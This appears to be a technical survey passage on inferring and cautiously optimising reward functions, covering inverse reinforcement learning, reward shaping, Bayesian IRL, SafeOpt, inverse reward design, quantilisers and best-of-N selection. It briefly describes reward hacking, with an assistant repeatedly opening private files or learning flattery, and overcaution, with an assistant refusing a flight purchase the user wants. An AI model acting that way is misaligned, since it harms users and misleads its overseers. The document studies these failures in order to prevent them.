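The company could also watch an experienced human assistant at work. Suppose this person interrupts when doing so raises the chance of finishing a task by 30 percentage points, but not when it raises the chance by only 10. If they choose perfectly under the formula with the penalty w, then w must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and every value in that range fits their behaviour equally well. Some researchers think a method should return the whole range, with a measure of how well each value fits, and let further evidence narrow it. If an algorithm returned only w = 0.2, the company couldn't tell from the result that 0.12 and 0.28 fit just as well.

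More observations would narrow this range. Supporters' stronger argument is that even unlimited observation of perfect behaviour usually leaves many possible rewards, so a single answer partly reflects how the algorithm breaks ties.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Its inputs are demonstrations, a model or simulator of the environment, and an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, and control engineers had studied a closely related problem since the 1960s.

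In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are usually many. They always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that prefers rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The rule gives a usable answer, but the researchers chose it rather than inferring it from the demonstrations.

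### Why different rewards lead to the same behaviour

Some changes to a reward function never affect the best policy. Suppose a reward received t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Choose any bounded function ψ of the current situation s, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

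Over L steps, the added terms sum to

Σ γᵗ (γψ(sₜ₊₁) − ψ(sₜ)) = γᴸψ(s_L) − ψ(s₀)

because the positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next. As L grows, the first remaining term goes to zero. The second depends only on the starting situation, which no action can change. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called this potential-based shaping. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is safe in every environment.

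For example, let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 while the office assistant has a private file open and 0 otherwise. Opening a file adds 0.45 to the reward, each further step with the file open subtracts 0.05, and closing it subtracts 0.5. If the assistant opens a file, leaves it open for two more steps and then closes it, the discounted changes sum to 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.0405 − 0.3645 = 0. This reward function appears to encourage prying, but it has the same best policy as the original.

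The full set of candidates sometimes has a simple formula. If the demonstrator's choices are random but favour better actions in a standard way, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every reward that produces a policy π as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × (average of ν at the next situation)

where ν can be any function of the situation (and, over a fixed number of steps, of the time). Each choice of ν gives a different reward and exactly the same behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous environments and adds another gap: demonstrations say nothing about rewards in situations the expert never reaches.

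A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Perfect choices show only which action is better. If mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows, their frequency also shows how much better that action is.

Critics can reply that this ambiguity is often harmless, since the company can train on any of the remaining rewards if they all lead to the same policy and the environment stays the same. But suppose the designer attached the extras above to the assistant's actions, and a software update then makes files close by themselves after one step. The assistant still earns 0.45 for opening a file but now loses only 0.05 on the next step, for a discounted gain of 0.405 per opening. This outweighs a penalty of w = 0.2, so the best policy may now be to open private files repeatedly.

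### BO-IRL

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, used a surrogate to map the rewards that fit a set of demonstrations. Their method, BO-IRL, replaces the measured score J with the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s), summed over every action in the demonstrations

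Here π_θ is the best policy for the reward with parameters θ. The full formula also has a term for the environment's responses, but that term is the same for every θ. A lower L means a better fit. If the policy gives three demonstrated actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, L is −log 0.36 = 1.02. A policy that chose between two actions at random with equal probability each time would have an L of 2.08.

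Each new θ needs a newly trained policy, so BO-IRL models L with a Gaussian process and picks the next θ by expected improvement.

The researchers' first attempt used standard kernels and did poorly because, as in BoRL, those kernels treat equivalent rewards as different points. One of their reward functions includes a constant that doesn't affect the best policy. Two rewards at opposite ends of the constant's range have identical values of L, but a standard kernel with a short length scale treats them as almost unrelated. The search therefore uses trials to find values it could have inferred from earlier ones.

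Their remedy, the ρ-projection (rho-projection), describes each reward by how it ranks a demonstration against random alternatives:

ρ(θ) = exp(R_θ(demonstration)) / (exp(R_θ(demonstration)) + Σ exp(R_θ(alternative)))

R_θ is the total discounted reward of a sequence of actions. The alternatives are random sequences with the same starting situation and length as the demonstration. When there are several demonstrations, each demonstration supplies one coordinate, and a squared-exponential kernel measures distances between the resulting points. Computing ρ requires no training, only adding up rewards along fixed sequences.

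Shaping adds −ψ(s₀) to every total, so the factor exp(−ψ(s₀)) appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The end term, γᴸψ(s_L), cancels exactly if all the sequences end in the same state, and otherwise shrinks as they get longer. With γ = 0.9 and 15 steps, it is still about a fifth of ψ(s_L), so the projection only approximately merges equivalent rewards in short tasks.

### One demonstration and two alternatives

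Suppose a human assistant finishes a task in three steps with one interruption. Random alternative A also takes three steps but doesn't finish or interrupt, and alternative B finishes with three interruptions. Ignoring discounting, the total rewards for w = 0.2 are 0.8, 0 and 0.4. Their exponentials are 2.23, 1 and 1.49, so ρ = 2.23/4.72 = 0.47.

| Reward | Demonstration | A | B | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
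| w = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| w = 0.2, plus 1 per step | 3.8 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.47 |
| w = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| w = 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.47 |
| w = 0.2, everything doubled | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.61 |

Adding 1 per step raises all three totals by 3 and leaves ρ unchanged, as intended. But the projection also maps w = 1 to almost the same point, although an assistant trained with it would have no reason to interrupt. The projection groups rewards by how well they explain the demonstrations, which can differ from how they would make an assistant behave. More demonstrations usually separate such cases.

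Doubling the reward moves ρ to 0.61, even though the best policy is the same. The formula assumes that demonstrators choose a sequence with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Under that assumption, a demonstrator with the doubled reward makes fewer mistakes, so the two rewards predict different demonstrations.

### Four test environments

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BO-IRL on four problems:

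- Gridworld: an agent collects coins on a 6 × 6 grid. The reward has three parameters.
- Börlange: drivers choose routes through a Swedish town with 7,288 road links. The search tunes three weights, including one on travel time.
- Point Mass Maze: a ball moves through a maze to a target. The parameters are the target's coordinates.
- Fetch-Reach: a simulated robot arm moves its gripper to a target. The parameters are a distance threshold and a penalty.

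The next table covers the first three. Each cell gives the share of runs that matched the expert's average true reward, followed by the average number of iterations this took. AIRL and GCL each learn a single reward and a policy together.

| Method | Gridworld | Börlange | Point Mass Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL, ρ kernel | 70%, 16.0 | 100%, 2.0 | 80%, 51.4 |
| BO-IRL, squared-exponential | 50%, 30.0 | 80%, 9.5 | 20%, 28.0 |
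| BO-IRL, Matérn | 60%, 22.2 | 100%, 5.6 | 20%, 56 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80%, 630.5 | 80%, 98 | – |
| AIRL | 70%, 70.4 | 100%, 80 | 80%, 90.0 |
| GCL | 40%, 277.5 | 80%, 375 | 0%, – |

In Gridworld, BO-IRL needed 16 iterations, compared with 630 for Bayesian IRL, but succeeded slightly less often. If each iteration were a 60-hour language-model run, BO-IRL would take 40 days and Bayesian IRL more than four years. The comparison with AIRL and GCL is less informative because their iterations don't include a full policy optimisation and so need less computation.

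The evidence for the ρ kernel is strongest in the maze, where it succeeded in 80% of runs and the standard kernels in 20%. In the other two environments, the kernels' results were closer and the spread was large. In Gridworld, the standard deviation of the 16 iterations was 15.6. The Börlange results in the table come from artificial drivers who followed a known reward. On real journeys, the ρ kernel fitted slightly worse than the standard ones.

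The maps support returning many rewards. In Börlange, the good fits formed long bands, because any reward with the right balance between travel time and left turns explained the routes. In both Gridworld and Börlange, the search also found rewards that fitted better than the true one. When demonstrations are limited, the best-fitting reward can easily differ from the true one.

### A better fit and a worse robot

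In Fetch-Reach, this difference affected the robot. The reward was

R = 0 if the gripper is within distance θ₀ of the target, otherwise θ₁

At iteration 11, the best reward so far had a small threshold θ₀, so the gripper had to approach the target to avoid the penalty. By iteration 90, the search had found a reward with a lower L and a much larger threshold. Policies trained on the later rewards succeeded less often, even though those rewards fit the demonstrations better.

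A loose threshold gives the same reward to every position inside a large sphere around the target. The gripper can therefore stop just inside the sphere, well short of the target, without losing any reward. A policy that does this is optimal for the reward the search found, but it doesn't complete the task.

Such a reward may fit better because it leads to a less decisive policy. Suppose the policy for a tight threshold gives the best of five movements a probability of 96% and the others 1% each, while the policy for a loose threshold gives all five 20%. If four of ten demonstrated movements are small corrections in unexpected directions, L is 18.7 for the tight threshold and 16.1 for the loose one. The loose threshold fits better because its policy makes fewer confident predictions, although it gives less information about what the demonstrator was trying to do.

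Similarly, in the maze, one search came close to the true target at iteration 4, then moved to rewards further away that had lower values of L but did not make the ball perform better.

Supporters take these results as evidence that a method should return several rewards, because a person who sees both spheres can immediately reject the large one. This requires someone to inspect the rewards. BO-IRL still ranks them by L, and a company that automatically trained on the top one would have ended up with the worse robot. Inspecting a sphere is also much easier than inspecting ten interacting weights in a language model's reward.

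### A posterior over rewards

Bayesian IRL, the older method in the table, assigns probabilities to the rewards themselves. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why this is useful with an expert who keeps returning to one state, where the same action can lead back to that state or to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the behaviour, so choosing just one explanation would be arbitrary.

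Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a and then acting optimally, and α measures how reliably the expert chooses well. If the expert can either interrupt, with a Q-value of 0.7, or wait, with a Q-value of 0.5, and α = 5, the expert interrupts 73% of the time. The posterior over rewards is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions.

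Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it:

1. Start with a random reward and compute its best policy.
2. Propose a small random change to the reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal, and update it if not.
4. Accept the new reward if it is more probable than the old one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2. After many steps, the rewards visited approximate the posterior.

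The σ of BO-IRL's surrogate measures uncertainty about L(θ), or how well a reward fits, while the posterior measures uncertainty about which reward is correct. Suppose BO-IRL has evaluated two rewards exactly and found L = 100 and L = 102, so σ is zero at both. If they are the only candidates and were equally likely beforehand, the first has a posterior probability of 88% and the second 12%. Evaluating them again would not change these probabilities, but twice as many demonstrations with the same pattern would raise the first to 98%.

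One could estimate a posterior from BO-IRL's map by multiplying the prior by exp(−μ(θ)), where μ is the predicted L. However, an error of 3 in μ would change a reward's probability by a factor of about 20.

If two rewards make the same predictions, no demonstration can change their relative probability, so it stays the same in the posterior as in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir discuss priors for tasks in which most states have little reward or a few goals have a lot. These assumptions are useful, but more data cannot correct them if the rewards in question fit the data equally well.

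The model of the demonstrator can also be wrong. If the human assistant rarely interrupts because they are shy, inference with this model will mistakenly give a high w, and more demonstrations will increase confidence in that value.

Sampling has been the main practical obstacle. When Balakrishnan and colleagues ran Bayesian IRL, its samples clustered near the true reward and missed other regions that fitted just as well. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds up sampling by working with Q-values first. Going from a reward to Q-values requires solving the whole task, but the reverse is a subtraction:

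R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (average of the highest Q-value in the next situation)

If Q* is 0.7 now, the highest next value is 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.25. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use the same relation, but instead of drawing samples they train a neural network to output a mean, a standard deviation and correlations for the Q-values. Their method is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on two Atari games. It relies on several approximations, such as treating the highest of several uncertain Q-values as normally distributed.

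### Choosing evidence that narrows the set

Changing the environment can distinguish between rewards that no amount of data from a single environment could. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity for demonstrators who follow the standard model of random choice. In the private-file example, an expert using the updated software would reveal whether opening files was ever worthwhile.

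*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but a skilled operator has to perform each demonstration. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations where the expert's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a given environment, shaping changes the reward without affecting behaviour, so demonstrations there provide no information about it.

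The method learned rewards that transferred as well as those learned by the alternatives, using up to five times fewer demonstrations. After the initial phase, the upper bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n over n rounds, however many environments are available. But this bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the company never thought to include private files as a feature, the method cannot learn their weight from any environment.

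A learner can also choose where a demonstration starts. One earlier rule picked starting points from which the expert's actions seemed hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can fail completely. Their grid has a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks at random, and a learner following the rule keeps requesting demonstrations that teach it nothing.

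Bajgar, Gould and colleagues propose two replacements. Reward-EIG chooses the start expected to reveal the most about the reward, while PAC-EIG chooses the one expected to reveal the most about where the learner's current policy is making serious mistakes. The choice between them depends on the purpose. A company that only wants a good assistant can stop asking about interruptions once it knows that waiting is better, but one that wants to reuse the reward elsewhere may still need to know how much better. The researchers prove bounds on the number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs, but they tested both rules only on small grids.

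Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators. They require a stated limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible policy, and keep only the rewards that respect every limit. Suppose a finished task earns 1 and each interruption subtracts w. One human assistant finishes 90% of tasks with two interruptions per task, another finishes 60% with none, and no other policies are possible. Their average rewards are 0.9 − 2w and 0.6. If each is within 0.1 of the best, the first limit requires w ≤ 0.2 and the second requires w ≥ 0.1. Neither bound assumes that either person is optimal.

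Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of rewards consistent with the evidence or leaves it unchanged. However, if someone's stated limit is too strict, the set may exclude the true reward. The set also still contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to choose among the remaining rewards.

### Inferring a language model's reward

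In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to language models. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. The data were pairs of short continuations, one from the trained model and one from the original. They represented the inferred reward as a weighted sum of the model's internal features, with a normal prior on the weights and a Bradley-Terry formula for the comparisons.

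They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time. They then trained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off mid-sentence. With the rewards from later rounds, it stayed on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as when they trained on the classifier itself.

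This is some of the most direct evidence that training on a reward too early, while many others still fit, can do harm. A narrow posterior can still be unsafe, because if a weighted sum of features cannot express the true reward, more data will narrow the posterior around the closest wrong one. The researchers could check for this because they had chosen the true reward themselves. No such check exists for the human assistant's reasons for interrupting. Inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer meant, can add information, but it also depends on a model of how people make mistakes.

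## The view that a learned value model should be optimised cautiously

A value model learned from comparisons, ratings or demonstrations has good evidence for some cases and almost none for others. Supporters of the fourth view would use such a model but object to simply maximising it. Where its estimates are uncertain, they treat a high one as a reason for care, because it may be high only by mistake.

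*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still mislead a policy, because optimisation concentrates on outputs where the error is large and positive. Suppose a policy chooses among 1,000 answers. 990 of them resemble the training data and have a true value of 0, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unlike anything the judges saw and have a true value of −0.5, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. About 90% of the time, one of the ten unfamiliar answers gets the highest score. If the policy instead ranks each answer by its score minus two standard deviations of its error, an unfamiliar answer ranks first only about 4% of the time.

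If a Bayesian model's posterior were exactly right, its mean would already allow for error, and choosing the output with the highest mean would give the best result on average. The case for extra caution therefore depends on claiming that learned models are often wrong about unfamiliar outputs, and that some failures are bad enough to be worth avoiding even if that lowers the average value.

### Optimism in testing, caution in deployment

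Standard acquisition functions instead favour uncertain settings. In the penalty-weight example, after two trials, an optimist who maximises the mean plus one standard deviation would choose no penalty (w = 0), where that value is 1.02. A cautious person who maximises the mean minus one standard deviation would use the same surrogate but choose a moderate penalty (w = 0.2), where the value is 0.40, compared with −0.17 at w = 0.

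Optimism does little damage in testing because the test corrects it. If the company trains an assistant at w = 0 and it scores −0.5, the optimistic estimate there falls from 1.02 to −0.38, and the search moves elsewhere after one wasted training run.

A policy trained on a frozen reward model gets no such correction, because nobody supplies new judgements that could lower the model's estimates. If the model overrates flattering answers, the policy learns to flatter, the model gives the new answers the same inflated scores, and thousands of updates reinforce the flattery.

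A company can therefore test optimistically and deploy cautiously, choosing its trials by the upper bound and the assistant it releases by the lower bound. With one trial left, it would train an assistant at w = 0, but if it had to release one today, it would release the one trained at w = 0.2.

This argument assumes that every test returns a score from outside the model, for example from a person or a physical machine. It also assumes that the score falls when the behaviour gets worse in ways people care about. A count of finished tasks alone does not meet this second condition.

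### Lower confidence bounds

The simplest cautious rule replaces each estimate with a low but plausible one:

LCB = μ − κσ

With κ = 0 this is the ordinary estimate, and a larger κ penalises uncertainty more. One way to set κ is to choose an acceptable error rate. If errors are normal, κ = 1.64 gives a bound that the true value falls below 5% of the time. That is too lenient when a policy picks from many answers, because about 50 in 1,000 would have true values below their bounds. The bound should therefore hold for all the candidates together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a bound of this kind from a chosen significance level. Its limit on the value lost by choosing cautiously shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons.

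Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect caution to the KL penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting point. They replace the single reward r with a distribution of plausible rewards and derive a cautious substitute:

r_cautious = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. For normally distributed rewards, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β). An answer whose reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.875 when β = 1, but −0.25 when β = 0.1. A weak KL penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so the formula subtracts more for uncertainty. Designers who train several reward models often use their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of the variance. All three are limits or approximations of this formula.

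Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a lower bound on a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They used best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, with no further training. Their measure of uncertainty comes from research on exploration, where an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations in which a small predictor network makes large errors. Yu and colleagues turned the bonus into a penalty:

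1. Take the reward model's internal features for a set of typical answers.
2. Train a small network to predict those features.
3. For each new answer, measure the prediction error, which should be larger if the answer is unusual.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and pick the highest result.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

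| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution helped on all three sets. On the two harder sets, however, the best rule was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward model. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format.

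A stronger penalty also improved accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, from 72.5% with a caution weight of 0.2 to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The researchers could compare these weights because they knew the correct answers. The right weight depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which a company has to learn from some outside check.

A lower bound also rules out unfamiliar answers that are better than anything in the training data. This matters little for a maths problem with a standard solution, but it could remove much of the benefit of searching when people want original ideas.

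### Safe search when a test can do harm

Optimistic testing is a bad idea if a trial can do damage that later trials cannot undo. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish a crash that spoils an experiment from one that destroys a robot or injures a patient. A few harmless crashes may be worth accepting, since bolder exploration can lead to a better final result. Stenger and colleagues describe an intermediate approach that lets the search break a limit only a fixed number of times.

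The danger of testing the office assistant depends on where the trial takes place. Opening a private file harms nobody in a mock office with invented documents, but it exposes a real file when the users are real. The company should therefore run risky trials in a harmless setting if it can, although a mock office is a less realistic test. If it cannot, it has to be cautious in its tests as well.

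SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the most popular method for this case. The user supplies a threshold h that no trial may fall below, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit L on how fast the score can change as θ moves. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a lower bound l(θ) = μ − κσ and an upper bound u(θ) = μ + κσ.
2. Add a setting θ′ to the safe set if some safe θ satisfies l(θ) − L × (distance from θ to θ′) ≥ h.
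3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound.
4. Also find the settings where a good result could enlarge the safe set.
5. From both groups, test the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose that after its first two trials, the company decides no further trial may score below 0, as the one at w = 0.8 did. It treats w = 0.2 as safe. With κ = 2, the lower bound there is 0.30. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit of w, every setting within 0.15 of w = 0.2 is also safe, so the company may test values from 0.05 to 0.35. This excludes w = 0, which the standard rules would test next. SafeOpt tests w = 0.05, where the surrogate is least certain. If that trial scores 0.5, the safe range grows to include w = 0.

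The value of L therefore matters greatly. With L = 1, the safe range would have included w = 0 from the start. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating L from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis. Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating it from trials on the real system, because those trials would already have to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does not use L and counts a setting as safe if its own lower bound exceeds the threshold. In the example, this would allow only values between about 0.13 and 0.27, and safety would depend entirely on the surrogate.

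SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, no trial breaks the safety limit, but only if the kernel is suitable and a bound on the function's roughness is known. The theory sets κ to that bound plus a term for noise. Fiedler and colleagues used test functions with a roughness of 10, so the correct κ would be above 10. In practice most people use 2 or 3, because larger values can stop the search from exploring at all.

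With κ = 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function, which is far too many for a method chosen because failures are unacceptable. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an alternative whose safety depends only on L and a known limit on the noise. It also performed better on several kinds of function, but the user still has to know L. Knowing L is harder with reward parameters, because no moderate L is valid where the score jumps.

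SafeOpt tries only settings it can reach through a chain of safe steps, so the best result it can achieve depends on the initial safe set (*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, 2016). If a better assistant lies beyond a range of bad ones, the search will never find it. SafeOpt also uses trials to enlarge the safe set in directions already known to be worse, a weakness that *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) tries to remove. The hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues list for SafeOpt and its variants tune controllers for machines such as quadcopters and legged robots, so they provide little evidence about reward functions for trained policies.

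### Inverse reward design

A policy may also meet situations that nobody considered when writing its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

P(θ_stated | θ_true) ∝ exp(α × average true reward of the behaviour that θ_stated produces in training)

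A larger α means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true reward. As with demonstrations, the stated reward cannot distinguish between candidate rewards that give the same ratings as each other to every behaviour possible in the training environment.

In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and targets, so the designer never thinks about lava. If the robot later encountered lava on a new map and took the stated reward literally, it might drive straight through. But any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior remains uncertain about that weight.

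The robot then needs a plan that takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose the direct route takes four steps, including one across lava, and the detour takes eight. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, and the reward for touching lava might be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. On average, the direct route is worth −0.4 and the detour −0.8, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case across reward functions sampled from the posterior. If the sample includes the −1 reward for lava, the worst case is −1.4 for the direct route and −0.8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

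In their experiments, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no sensor reading labelled as lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The behaviour the cautious robot reasoned from had been planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to infer a weighted-sum reward that matched this behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

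The designer controls how cautious the robot is by choosing α, a prior, and whether to take the worst case separately at each step or once for the whole plan, rather than by setting a single threshold. In the experiments, the step-by-step version was more robust. With one worst case for the whole plan, a single sampled reward function has to assign low reward to every dangerous terrain, and a small sample may not contain such a function.

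The designer must also choose a reference point, because the worst case depends on which outcome counts as zero. If waiting counts as zero under every candidate reward, the robot will wait unless acting is better under all of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same choice between states, whole paths and comparisons with a baseline.

This kind of planning misses unexpected benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Similarly, an office assistant whose designers never tested it on payments might refuse to buy a flight that the user badly wants. The researchers suggest having the system ask its designer, which adds a question but recovers the lost value.

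The evidence comes from small grid maps and rewards that are weighted sums of features. Computing the posterior also requires solving a planning problem many times. For a language model, each solution could require a training run, so applying the method directly would take a very large amount of compute.

### Quantilisers

A company may have no usable estimate of uncertainty but still trust a source of behaviour, such as records of what human assistants do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser for this case. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to how common each action is there.

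This limits the damage from harms that the value estimate leaves out. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, and the probability of every other action falls to zero. So if c(a) ≥ 0 is the unmeasured cost of action a,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If 1 in 1,000 human actions exposes a private file, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 exposes one at most 1% of the time, even if every harmful action is in the top tenth. With q = 0.001, the harmful actions could fill the entire top 0.1%, so the assistant might expose a file every time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, no strategy with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm does better.

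The bound applies to a single choice. If the assistant makes two choices in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful pair of actions can become up to 100 times as likely, and a harmful sequence of ten up to ten billion times as likely. Taylor also found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A company could quantilise whole plans instead, but it would then need a trusted distribution over plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where a trusted distribution comes from and how to set q. Lowering q raises the risk but seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *when to use quantilization* gives one reason to trust human behaviour as the base distribution: teachers may forget to mention some failures in a reward function, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. A quantiliser with this base gives up any action that people almost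 never take, including excellent ones.

Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee, and a smaller N makes it more cautious. An answer with probability p in one draw appears among N draws with probability at most Np, so the expected cost is at most N times the base model's. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as q = 0.1, while the bound for best-of-8,192 is too loose to be of much use.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tried to make it safe to use a large N. Their algorithm draws many answers and accepts each with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. However many answers it draws, the algorithm can't make any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was in the base model. The next table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws.

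| Reward model | Best-of-N | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest. Across three tasks and four reward models, cautious selection had the higher average in eight of twelve cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also gave cautious selection an advantage, because the researchers picked the best setting for it and left N at 8,192.

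Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that ordinary best-of-N is better than this suggests. In the earlier experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the cautious algorithm, either in accuracy or in the number of draws it needed. They also proved that best-of-N is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the chosen answer, if the reward model ranks typical pairs well. They agree that too large an N does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the right strength of selection, and reports that it significantly outperforms standard best-of-N. A company may gain more from choosing N carefully than from using a more elaborate rule.

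### Early stopping

The company can also stop training before the policy has fully exploited the reward model's mistakes. This requires a second score that the policy is not trained to maximise, such as success on tasks outside the training set. The company checks that score at intervals, stops training when it falls, and keeps the version that scored highest.

A single fall in the quality score may be noise, so a stopping rule has to specify how many falls to wait for. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated computing cluster. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality rose and then fell, while in the other 40% it kept improving. Stopping after two consecutive falls caught 99% of the failing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at its halfway point also caught the failing runs but cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Monitoring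 the training loss instead of an outside score missed more than 60% of the failures.

A rule that waited for four falls in quality stopped almost no runs early. Checks came after every 15% of a run, and quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through, so few runs had time for four falls. Checking after every 5% saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. The researchers built the rise and fall in quality into their simulator, so these figures can help in setting the rule but are weak evidence of how often it would work on real models.

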